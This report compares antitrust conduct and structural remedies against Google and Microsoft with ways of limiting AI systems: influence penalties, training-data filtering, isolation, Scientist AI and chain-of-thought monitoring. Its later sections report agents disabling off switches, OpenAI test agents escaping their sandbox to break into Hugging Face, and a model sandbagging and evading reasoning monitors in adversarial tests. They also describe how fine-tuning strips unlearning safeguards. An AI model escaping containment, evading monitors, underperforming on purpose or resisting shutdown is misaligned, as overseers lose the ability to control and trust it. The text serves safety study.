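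The ban is weaker than a sale because Google controls the software at both ends and could reopen the channel in any update, whereas a buyer of AdX or DFP would have its own reasons to keep it closed. The ban also does not stop AdWords from sending its best bids to AdX and weaker ones to Prebid. The order therefore forbids Google to steer bids toward its own products merely because it owns them, though bids may still go wherever they best meet an advertiser's goals. To enforce this restriction on steering, the monitor will have to work out why AdWords sent a bid where it did. That is closer to the question of purpose that troubles examiners under the Volcker rule.

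### Who chooses the monitor, and who pays?

A monitor works for the court or the plaintiffs but usually depends on the company for money and information. Under the US Microsoft decree, Microsoft paid for a technical committee with three members: one chosen by the plaintiffs, one by Microsoft, and a third by the first two. Sharing the choice gives the company some confidence in the monitor, but a monitor who hopes for further appointments may not want to offend the side that nominates candidates.

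In the ad tech case, Google and the DOJ disagree about who should nominate candidates for compliance monitor. The DOJ wants to name several candidates and let Google choose among them, while Google proposes the reverse. Whoever writes the list can exclude anyone it considers too strict or too lenient, so it probably has more influence than the side that makes the final choice.

The search judgment created a committee of five experts. In *Designing the Technical Committee*, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the five will need a staff of engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists. The report, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center on technology policy, recommends a predictable annual budget, because a committee that needs approval for each expense may have to wait to investigate. Contributors to the report include employees of DuckDuckGo, a competing search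 engine, and adMarketplace, a search advertising company, so it reflects the interests of some of the companies that the remedy is meant to help.

### What a monitor can see and do

The more access a monitor has, the more it can reduce the company's information advantage. According to Arnao and colleagues, Microsoft's technical committee succeeded largely because it had people at the company's offices and could interview employees, read source code and test products. It also turned the decree's broad language into benchmarks that engineers could measure. Even with this access, useful protocol documentation took years to arrive.

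Judge Brinkema's monitor will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code. The DOJ also wants the judgment to require Google to "cooperate fully" and give "full and complete access" to current and former personnel. The judge's opinion gives the monitor less oversight than the government sought, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

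Source code alone may not show why a particular ad won, so the order requires Google to explain how DFP selects ads and to produce a data file for each ad it serves. The file must show the candidate prices, any adjustments and the reason for the choice. Suppose an outside exchange bids $2.00 for a space and AdX wins with a bid of $1.90 because Google reduced the outside bid by 15 cents. The file should show that reduction, and the monitor can then ask whether the same adjustment applied to AdX. Because Google writes the files, someone also has to check that they match what the system did.

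In the search case, a competitor may use syndicated results for only part of its queries, and that share must fall over time as it builds its own search engine. Nobody routinely measures this share, so the committee will help establish a way to do it. Mehta will also consult the committee on how often Google must share user data. Old data may be of little use to a competitor, but each delivery creates another risk to users' privacy.

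Arnao and colleagues want the search committee to look for violations instead of waiting for complaints. Under their plan, Google's compliance officer would regularly report how long competitors wait for access, how much data they receive and how fast syndicated results arrive. The committee would test Google's systems before they went into use. It would also accept complaints through a standard procedure. It would treat any dispute lasting more than 30 days as a likely problem and take it to the court if Google had caused the delay.

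This plan answers part of Kwoka and Moss's objection that supervisors depend on frightened customers. But competitors will still have to report problems that do not appear in Google's figures, and the report says they will not speak candidly without strong protection against retaliation. Mehta refused to include a general anti-retaliation clause in the judgment, so the committee will have to rely mainly on keeping complaints confidential.

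The committee also has to watch the companies that the remedy is meant to help. To receive data or syndicated results, a company must become a "Qualified Competitor" by meeting security standards and showing that it plans to compete. Google warned that a company could qualify, abandon its plans and keep the benefits, or merely resell Google's results under its own name, so it asked for a new certification every year. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits when suspicion arose. Mehta agreed with Google because an audit might come only after someone had misused the data.

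A monitor can report a breach but normally cannot punish one. In the search case the plaintiffs enforce the judgment, so they must take a violation to Mehta and ask him to hold Google in contempt. The Microsoft decree made enforcement harder by barring the committee's members from testifying and keeping their findings out of enforcement proceedings. That rule may have encouraged Microsoft's employees to speak freely with the committee, but the plaintiffs had to gather their own evidence to seek any penalty.

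A court may also extend an order. The Microsoft decree allowed one extension of up to two years for willful and systematic violations, although Judge Kollar-Kotelly relied on her general power to modify the decree when she extended it in 2008. Brinkema's six-year order can be extended if Google has not fully carried it out, according to the Israeli news site Ynet's *גוגל על ספסל הנאשמים*. Google therefore has less to gain from delay, since the court may add the lost time to the end of the order.

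### The limits on a European trustee

The European Commission has less freedom to create a monitor than an American judge does. In March 2004 it found that Microsoft had abused its dominance, partly by withholding information that competing servers needed to work with Windows. It told Microsoft to propose a monitoring trustee with access, independently of the Commission, to the company's documents, employees, premises and source code. Microsoft was to pay the full cost.

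In September 2007, in *Microsoft v Commission*, the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the finding of abuse but annulled the part of the decision that required Microsoft to accept and pay for a monitoring trustee. The court held that the Commission could hire an outside expert to advise it, but could not give its own investigative powers to a trustee who might act without its instructions, at the request of third parties and with no time limit. The regulation then in force also did not allow the Commission to charge a company for the cost of monitoring compliance after a finding of infringement.

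The Commission had already appointed a trustee in 2005, the computer scientist Neil Barrett, from candidates that Microsoft suggested. In 2009 it replaced the full-time role with technical consultants it could hire when needed. The Commission kept the power to impose penalties itself, and in 2008 it fined Microsoft €899 million for charging competitors unreasonable prices for the information. A court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

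The judgment matters less when a company offers commitments to end a case, because the company can agree to appoint and pay for a trustee and to open its records. The court was also applying an older regulation. Regulation 1/2003 now gives the Commission express power to impose behavioral remedies, so the Commission might win a new dispute about trustees. Until it does, the recommendation by Sciaudone and colleagues to make trustees standard will be easier to follow for commitments than for orders against an unwilling company.

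### Is supervision faster than a sale?

Judge Brinkema gave speed as a reason for behavioral remedies. During closing arguments she said they could go forward during an appeal, while a divestiture would probably be harder to enforce until the appeal ended (Digiday, *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire*). Moving AdX to a buyer might then have taken another five to eight years. Publishers now losing money to Google's auction rules would have received little help in the meantime.

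Google made a related argument in its post-trial brief. It said the plaintiffs' lead economist had agreed, when Brinkema questioned him, that a sale would be unnecessary if behavioral remedies were well designed and enforced. Most critics of behavioral remedies could accept that statement, because they doubt that the remedies will be well enforced.

A breakup would also have caused considerable disruption. Google says its advertising technology handles 55 million requests per second, and many websites depend on the income it brings them. More than 90 percent of the publishers that use DFP pay nothing for it, and Brinkema thought a sale might raise their costs.

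A behavioral remedy is also easier to undo than a sale, though it can't always be undone completely. If the appeals court rejects Mehta's finding of liability, Google can stop syndicating its search results, but it can't easily recover data that competitors have already used. Being able to undo a remedy matters more in these cases because both judges expected AI to change the markets.

The search case has so far weakened the argument from speed. On October 26, 2026, Google told Mehta that the enforcers were demanding measures beyond his order (Dreid, 2026, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Four days later, Mehta expressed concern that preparation for the remedies was still dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). If the six-year term began on schedule, 60 days after the court entered the judgment, about nine months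 of it had passed by then.

The ad tech remedies will also need time to start working. If Google takes the full 15 months to implement them and the term starts when the judgment takes effect, all the duties would be in force for four years and nine months. Montoya therefore doubts that the order will end Google's monopoly. A sale would not have expired, but it would have taken even longer to complete.

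Arnao and colleagues expect Google to resist, concluding from European enforcement that it has reasons to exploit unclear procedures and choose designs that formally comply but work poorly for competitors. Even if Google obeys the rules, they may permit too much. The California Lawyers Association reports that many critics find it jarring that Google can still pay for default placement after Mehta concluded that such payments harmed competition.

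The companies that should benefit from the order are divided or cautious. PubMatic, whose exchange competes with AdX, expects it to create "a level playing field for all market participants", according to AdExchanger's *Google won't have to break up its ad tech business*. But equal access does not guarantee customers. The Trade Desk, an independent company that helps advertisers buy ad space, reported a rare fall in quarterly revenue in November, and Digiday attributes its difficulties partly to competition from Amazon and the spread of AI tools.

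The request for a breakup may have had some effect even though it failed. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Google's executives repeatedly offered new concessions while testifying at the remedies trial, and that the company added more afterward. These included a promise that AdWords would not discriminate when bidding, and more disclosure about how the auctions work. The DOJ was describing its own success, but a company that could lose its exchange has good reason to offer more.

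That pressure will weaken if companies stop believing that a judge will order a sale. The DOJ and FTC have now failed three times to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Amazon and Apple still face monopolization trials.

### Merger authorities soften their stance

Authorities have long preferred structural remedies in merger cases. In 2025, American and British officials became more willing to negotiate. That May, the FTC allowed the software company Synopsys to buy Ansys if the companies sold several products. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a statement that the agency would again settle merger cases when a remedy resolved its concerns. He still preferred structural remedies and was suspicious of behavioral ones.

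A month later, however, the FTC accepted a purely behavioral remedy for the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic. It barred Omnicom from steering advertising away from publishers because of their political views, unless a client asked it to. The same month, the DOJ settled its case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks with a hybrid remedy, the sale of one networking business and a license to some of Juniper's software. In May 2026, leaders of both agencies supported this return to settlements, but did not express a general preference for conduct orders.

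Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) moved further toward behavioral remedies. Its 2018 guidance had treated them as generally unsuitable for the first stage of an investigation, when the authority wants a clear-cut solution. In December 2024, after a full investigation, it cleared the merger of the mobile operators Vodafone and Three, relying on binding promises to invest in their network over eight years and to protect some prices temporarily. It began reviewing its policy in March 2025, and in October it published draft guidance more open to behavioral remedies, including at the first stage. In the Vodafone case, the CMA could share the monitoring with Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, which already collects information from mobile networks, but many other industries have no such regulator.

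## Which limits on an AI system must be measured, and which are built in?

An AI system may gain more influence than its task requires. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) would rather an office cleaning robot did not carry water into a room of delicate electronics, even if it has no plan to clean anything there. Similarly, a software agent, a program that acts on its own to complete a task, might obtain an administrator's password just to move a few files.

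Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an agent trained to pursue a harmless goal may still seek control over its surroundings, because more control helps it achieve almost any goal.

Designers can limit an AI system's influence in two ways. A measured limit works only while some quantity, such as the influence itself, is measured correctly. A built-in limit comes from what the system lacks, such as knowledge, tools, access or goals. A measured limit resembles a conduct order, while a built-in limit is more like a structural remedy. This analogy is the report's own, as researchers do not appear to have compared AI limits with antitrust remedies.

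### Empowerment

To limit influence by measuring it, designers first have to define it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives one later through its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information about the agent's actions that its later observations could contain:

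Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, and S is the agent's sensor reading after the last one. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is the amount of information, in bits, that the reading gives about the actions. It depends on p(a), the probability of each sequence. The formula uses the probabilities that maximize I(A; S), so empowerment describes what the agent could do rather than what it is likely to do.

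If an agent has eight possible sequences of actions and each reliably produces a different reading, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If all eight produce the same reading, its empowerment is zero. Noise also reduces empowerment. A reliable light switch gives one bit, but a switch that does the opposite of what the agent intends 11 percent of the time gives only about half a bit.

Klyubin and colleagues expected agents to maximize empowerment, because animals and people tend to do better in situations that leave them more options. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing it instead. An agent locked in a small room gains empowerment when it gets a key, so a penalty would discourage it from picking up keys it doesn't need.

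"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalizing an agent for its empowerment, a measure of its potential control over its environment, but concludes that the idea would not work as written. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses gives an agent one bit of empowerment, the same as a light switch. An agent also has maximum empowerment if someone nearby writes down everything it does, even if its actions have no other effect. A penalty could even encourage damage, since an agent might destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

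Empowerment also counts only the influence that an agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a person may be able to make a particular neuron fire, which a neurosurgeon could see, but the person doesn't know of this control if they never perceive the result. This restriction is reasonable in a theory of how animals behave, but it is a serious gap in a safety limit, because an agent could do great harm where its sensors do not reach and the measure would not count it.

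*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers a different penalty, for reducing empowerment, which measures how much control the agent has. This penalty might discourage irreversible damage. But if an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place, the vase would be destroyed and the agent's empowerment could stay the same, because empowerment doesn't measure what the agent has done to get or keep control.

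Empowerment is also hard to calculate. An agent with five possible actions has almost 10 million possible sequences of ten actions, and the formula needs the probability of every reading after each sequence. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute". Researchers usually approximate it, sometimes with neural networks, so a penalty would depend on an estimate even if the definition were right.

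Two papers from 2026 measure people's empowerment instead of the machine's. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a version of empowerment in which a person can adjust each action to what has happened so far. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes an objective that rewards an AI system for preserving human power. It argues from simplified situations that such a system would follow orders and avoid irreversible changes. Its measure of power relies on a model of how people behave. If that model underestimates how much a change would restrict people, the system could take power from them and still score well.

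### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed another way to measure influence. They objected that empowerment depends too much on how a programmer encodes the agent's actions. Under attainable utility preservation, designers give the agent its task and a set of auxiliary goals that it is not supposed to pursue. The agent loses reward for any action that changes how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals.

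The auxiliary goals stand in for everything the designers forgot to mention. A factory robot that spills paint, for example, makes every goal that involves a clean floor harder to achieve. The designers don't have to include the goal they really care about, or even choose the auxiliary goals carefully. In the 2019 experiments, a computer generated them at random.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use the average change:

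Score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

In this formula, s is the current situation, a is an action the agent could take and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the reward for the task, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took the action and then did its best to achieve that goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. The 2019 version adds up the changes and divides the total by a scaling factor instead of averaging them.

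The vertical bars mean that increases count as much as decreases. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off. If it avoids the shutdown, it can achieve nearly all the auxiliary goals better than if it had done nothing. A penalty for decreases alone would not discourage this.

To calculate the penalty for one action, the agent needs two estimates for each auxiliary goal, one for taking the action and one for doing nothing. The 2019 experiments used 30 auxiliary goals and five actions, including doing nothing, so the agent needed 150 estimates in every situation. It has to learn them by trial and error, because each describes a future in which it pursues a goal it isn't meant to pursue, and it can't check that by looking.

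The designers also have to decide what counts as doing nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly stopping may be far from passive if a robot is carrying a heavy box. If designers measure the agent's effects against the world's starting state, the agent may resist ordinary changes that it did not cause. If they measure against a world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed. Turner and colleagues therefore compare the effects of acting and not acting at each step.

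### One decision with a wrong reading

Suppose an office agent must organize some files. Action A, taking administrator rights over the whole network, finishes the job quickly and earns a reward of 5. Action B, requesting access to one folder, is slower and earns 3. The two auxiliary goals are sending messages to all employees and editing the company's database. Action A changes the agent's ability to achieve these goals by 4 and 3 respectively, while action B changes it by 0.5 for each goal.

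The average change is 3.5 for A and 0.5 for B. With a penalty weight of 1, A scores 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and B scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the agent chooses B. If the estimates are only half the true change, A scores 3.25 and B scores 2.75, so the agent chooses A and takes over the network.

| Estimate of the change | Penalty weight | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |
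| Two thirds of the true change | 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | Tie |
| Half the true change | 1 | 3.25 | 2.75 | A |
| Half the true change | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |
| Correct | 7 | −19.5 | −0.5 | Neither, if doing nothing scores 0 |

Doubling the weight corrects for estimates that are half what they should be, but the designers would have to know the size of the error. If they choose a very high weight to be safe, the agent does nothing.

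When an agent has many options, an occasional error can also become a likely failure. Suppose it has ten ways to take over the network, each with the reward and effects of A. It estimates the effects correctly for nine of them, which score 1.5, and at half their true size for the tenth, which scores 3.25. The agent picks the tenth because it scores highest, so the one wrong estimate in ten determines what happens. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that an agent planning with a flawed model of the world can discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

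The designers could instead make A unavailable by never giving the agent a way to obtain administrator rights, so that an error in the estimates could not give it control of the network. The agent would then choose B unless the estimated change was more than six times the actual change, in which case it would do nothing.

That protection fails if the designers did not list another action, C, that has the same effect as A. For instance, the agent might ask a program with administrator rights to move the files. If the designers removed A but set no penalty, C would earn 5 and the agent would prefer it to B. With an accurate penalty, C would score only 1.5 and the agent would choose B. People who draft conduct orders also struggle to list every way a firm could disadvantage a rival. Using both limits helps because the penalty can discourage unlisted actions, and the missing access still blocks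 A when the estimates are wrong.

### Tests of attainable utility preservation

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five very small grid worlds. In each, an agent could cause harm, for example by pushing a crate into a corner or disabling its own off switch. An ordinary agent caused the harm in three of the worlds. An agent that used the full method, with a perfect model of each world, avoided it in all five. A simpler version, which had no model, disabled the off switch because it measured the wrong change.

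The cause was a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. At the discount rate in the experiments, staying on indefinitely is worth 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so doing nothing is worth 249. The measured change from disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and being shut down is 250. The full method avoided the error by simulating several steps of inaction, which requires a reliable model of what will happen.

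The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a much more complex game with billions of possible states. The agent earned points by building or removing patterns of cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed fragile green patterns that were not part of its reward. On four tasks, adding the penalty reduced side effects to between 28 and roughly 75 percent of the unpenalized agent's level. The penalized agent earned more reward on some tasks and less on another.

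These results are encouraging, but they depended on settings that the researchers could not fully explain. The agent did well with one auxiliary goal and worse with four or eight, although more goals had reduced side effects in the earlier experiments. When the researchers raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving. They also trained the network that estimated the changes, then froze it while the agent continued to learn. Its estimates could become less accurate if the agent or its surroundings later changed.

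Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates may miss an agent's distant effects, and they warn developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty." In a later review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans likewise found early results promising for some side effects but said that important challenges remained. An agent in a real company's network would have far more actions and delayed effects to estimate than one in SafeLife.

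### Missing knowledge and missing tools

Developers can remove documents about a dangerous subject from a language model's training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A built-in limit is attractive for these models because the developer cannot supervise downloaded copies, and anyone who has a copy can remove a separate monitoring program.

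Removing a subject from the training data makes the model less useful on closely related subjects. Suppose a collection has 1 million documents, of which 1,000 explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A filter catches 95 percent of these and wrongly removes 2 percent of the others. The model still learns from 50 dangerous documents and loses about 20,000 harmless ones, many of which may concern vaccines or the treatment of infections. A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous documents but probably discard more harmless ones.

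Filtering training data also involves measurement, since someone or something must judge which documents are dangerous. But the developer does this before training, and the model lacks the knowledge whether or not anyone measures its actions afterward. A user could still supply the missing information in a question, or a search tool could retrieve it, so the limit works best when the system cannot search for it.

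A second option is to give the system no tools or network access. Bengio and colleagues use the term "affordances" for the actions open to a system and its resulting ability to affect the world. A model that can only write answers cannot send a payment or change a database, however much it knows. Amodei and colleagues similarly expect systems that only make recommendations to have less potential for harm than those that directly control machines.

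A person then has to carry out the system's recommendations. If an agent proposes 200 file changes a day and each takes one minute to check and make, that person spends more than three hours a day on them. The system also cannot look up today's prices or run a program to see whether it works. For many customers, these limits would remove the main reason to buy an agent.

An AI system that runs inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment, can still have influence because its answers can affect what its operators do. Bengio and colleagues add that limiting an agent to acting through the internet is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because human hackers cause great damage that way and the head of an organization can now run it entirely remotely.

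### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI with no goals and few ways of acting. It would answer questions about the world without trying to change it. They think loss of control requires a combination of intelligence, affordances (ways of acting) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning). Removing one of these properties should prevent most forms of loss of control, but the proposal restricts both affordances and goals in case one restriction fails.

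The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and assigns each a probability, favoring simple theories that fit the data well. An inference machine then uses all the theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

Suppose someone asks how likely a new industrial process is to release a toxic gas. One theory has a probability of 70 percent and implies a 1 percent chance of a release. Another has a probability of 30 percent and implies a 50 percent chance. The inference machine should output 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50%, or 15.7 percent. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would output 1 percent.

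The system is supposed to have no goals because its theories and data determine exactly one correct probability for each question. A system trained to report that probability cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world. It also carries no goals or memory from one question to the next. A language model trained only to predict text also lacks goals, in Bengio and colleagues' view, but developers usually add them when they train it further to follow instructions and please users.

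Even an honest prediction can influence events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may persuade the other side's supporters to stay home. To avoid this, the operators could ask the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on anything else.

The main drawback of Scientist AI is that it would not carry out tasks. A biologist could ask which of several explanations for a disease is most likely and use the answer to design an experiment, but a person or another system would have to run it. Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI would still provide many of AI's benefits, including faster scientific research. This is plausible for research but less so for customer service or office work, where customers want the system to complete the task itself.

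The full version was a research plan in 2025. Exact calculation over all possible theories is infeasible, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The correct answer is guaranteed to be unique only if training succeeds completely. Researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular subjects. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system safer by bringing it closer to the correct probabilities. With an influence penalty, more computing power could improve the estimates of an agent's influence, but it could also help the agent find actions whose effects those estimates miss.

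Users could also make Scientist AI part of an agent, even though it has no goals of its own. They could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, use other software to carry out each answer, and report the results in the next question. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for security measures and legal rules as well as technical safeguards.

One of the safeguards Bengio and colleagues propose is a measured limit. Scientist AI could act as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action another AI system proposes, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. With a threshold of 5 percent, it would block the industrial process in the example if it estimated the probability of harm at 15.7 percent, but allow it at 1 percent. The guardrail works only while its estimates are good enough, and Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable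 as the system it guards.

### Motive and checking in AI systems

Measured limits on an AI system can be told apart from built-in ones by the same two questions used for remedies, which are whether the motive is gone and whether someone must keep checking. An AI system has a motive in this sense if its goal or training reward favors gaining influence.

| Limit | Motive to gain influence | Repeated checking |
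|---|---|---|
| Penalty on empowerment or on changes in attainable utility | Remains, but the penalty offsets it when the estimate is right | At every action |
| Filtered training data | Unchanged | Of the data before training, and again if someone adds data or a search tool |
| No tools or network access | Unchanged | Whenever someone changes the software or its permissions |
| Scientist AI that only answers questions | Absent, if the design works | Of its training and of how people use its answers |
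| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Remains in the system it guards | At every action |

The penalties most closely resemble conduct orders. In the office agent example, administrator rights still help with the task, so the reward for A remains 5, just as a pipeline company still profits from delaying a rival under an equal-terms order. The penalty changes the choice only if it is large enough and the measurement is accurate. But a company pays only if someone proves a violation, whereas the training process automatically penalizes whatever change it measures.

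Filtering an AI system's data or withholding tools from it removes some of the means to act on a motive but leaves the motive in place, so these limits don't fit fully into either the structural or the behavioral category. The closest antitrust example is the ban on AdWords bidding directly into Google's ad server, which is easy to check but also easy for Google to undo. Similarly, an AI developer can check a list of permissions without estimating the influence of every action, but can also easily restore network access.

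Only Scientist AI is meant to remove the motive, as a divestiture does. But a successful divestiture also creates a separate business, and according to Kwoka, its pursuit of profit helps maintain the remedy. A refinery's new owner would complain if the pipeline company tried to regain control. Scientist AI would have no comparable reason to resist if its developer gave it goals or connected it to tools, so a person would have to prevent that.

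All of these limits apply to the AI system, not to the company that builds it. Turner and colleagues warn that if a penalty reduces performance, developers may cut corners on safety to gain a competitive advantage. Developers face the same pressure with built-in limits when customers will pay more for a system that has the missing knowledge or tools.

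## Do built-in limits on AI hold without monitoring?

A built-in limit could spare developers the work of measuring an AI system's influence, but only if the limit stays in place. *Deep Ignorance* describes one of the most thorough tests so far, in which researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data of several language models, then tried to teach the models the removed material.

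### Missing knowledge under attack

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the dangerous topics. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained at most one of these words and passed without further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, then checked the rest. This filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had flagged, about one in twelve.

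The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers tested them on harmless biology questions related to the dangerous topics. A model could beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 for guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a harder version they made each model judge every answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge showed no decline.

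Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from texts on the filtered subjects, and the models substantially resisted the training. But attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Most of those safeguards used unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge the model has already learned.

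Unlearning seems to fail because the knowledge is still in the model. *Deep Ignorance* quotes one explanation, that later training typically puts a thin "wrapper" over what the model knows, and a little more training removes it. The additional training does not have to be malicious. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, a leading suppression method called circuit breaking rapidly became ineffective, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A company that adapts a downloaded model for its own business could therefore disable such a safeguard by accident.

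Even so, 10,000 steps is not much training, and an attacker who had got that far could run a few thousand more at little cost. The researchers expect the main obstacle to be finding good text to train on. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. But that expense protects a filtered model only until someone publishes a suitable collection, and the developer would have no control over that.

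The limit failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers had another language model generate 1,000 questions, each meant to be easy for a non-expert who had read a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking helped to prevent the models from using supplied information in this way, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. However, no combination they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They also note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little danger.

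*Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could use this weakness deliberately, by connecting the model to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only. Scientists could then use the model for legitimate work, but the limit would also depend on someone deciding correctly whom to trust.

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on exact knowledge. If they are right, a developer can filter out some of the knowledge needed to cause harm, but can't remove a motive to seek influence by deleting the documents that mention it.

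### Checking the wall

Isolation, the other main built-in limit, failed in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment the company believed was closed and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This account comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

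OpenAI had been relying heavily on the wall. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards because the purpose was to test their hacking skills. The technical report maintains that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have recognized the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgment after the event, but if it is correct, a measured limit would have caught what the built-in one let through.

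A developer cannot check agents' isolation just by reading a list of permissions, because the list includes only the routes that the designers know about. Testers have to try to break the isolation, with about as much skill and persistence as the agents inside. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an unknown flaw. A tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. If 1,000 agents make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent, so the isolation would probably pass the test and then fail in use.

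OpenAI has since said that it is investing in continuous testing, in which its own models carry out simulated attacks. It also kept a significant number of its training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Simulated attacks take less work than judging every action an agent takes, but the developer must repeat them whenever it changes the environment or runs a more capable model in it.

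Someone also has to act on test results, or better tests will not help much. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

### When the monitor sees less

Measured limits can weaken too. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other software to scan this text for signs of misbehavior. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly deployed model up to that point, and reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which describes the decrease as "substantial."

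OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating there. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

These results show what Astra can do when instructed, which is different from what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The company found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior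 as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fewer flags can mean better behavior or a weaker monitor. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 percent, producing 80 flags. If the new model produces 40, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor working as well as before, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40 percent. OpenAI's other tests support the first explanation, but the number of flags alone isn't enough to establish it. Similarly, an antitrust agency that receives no complaints about a conduct order can't tell from that alone whether the company is complying or its violations are going undetected.

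Whether people can read a model's reasoning also depends on how the developer builds the model. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less alarmed by the effect on Astra than by the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. Such a standard would protect monitoring by restricting what developers may build, so a measured limit would depend partly on a built-in limit.

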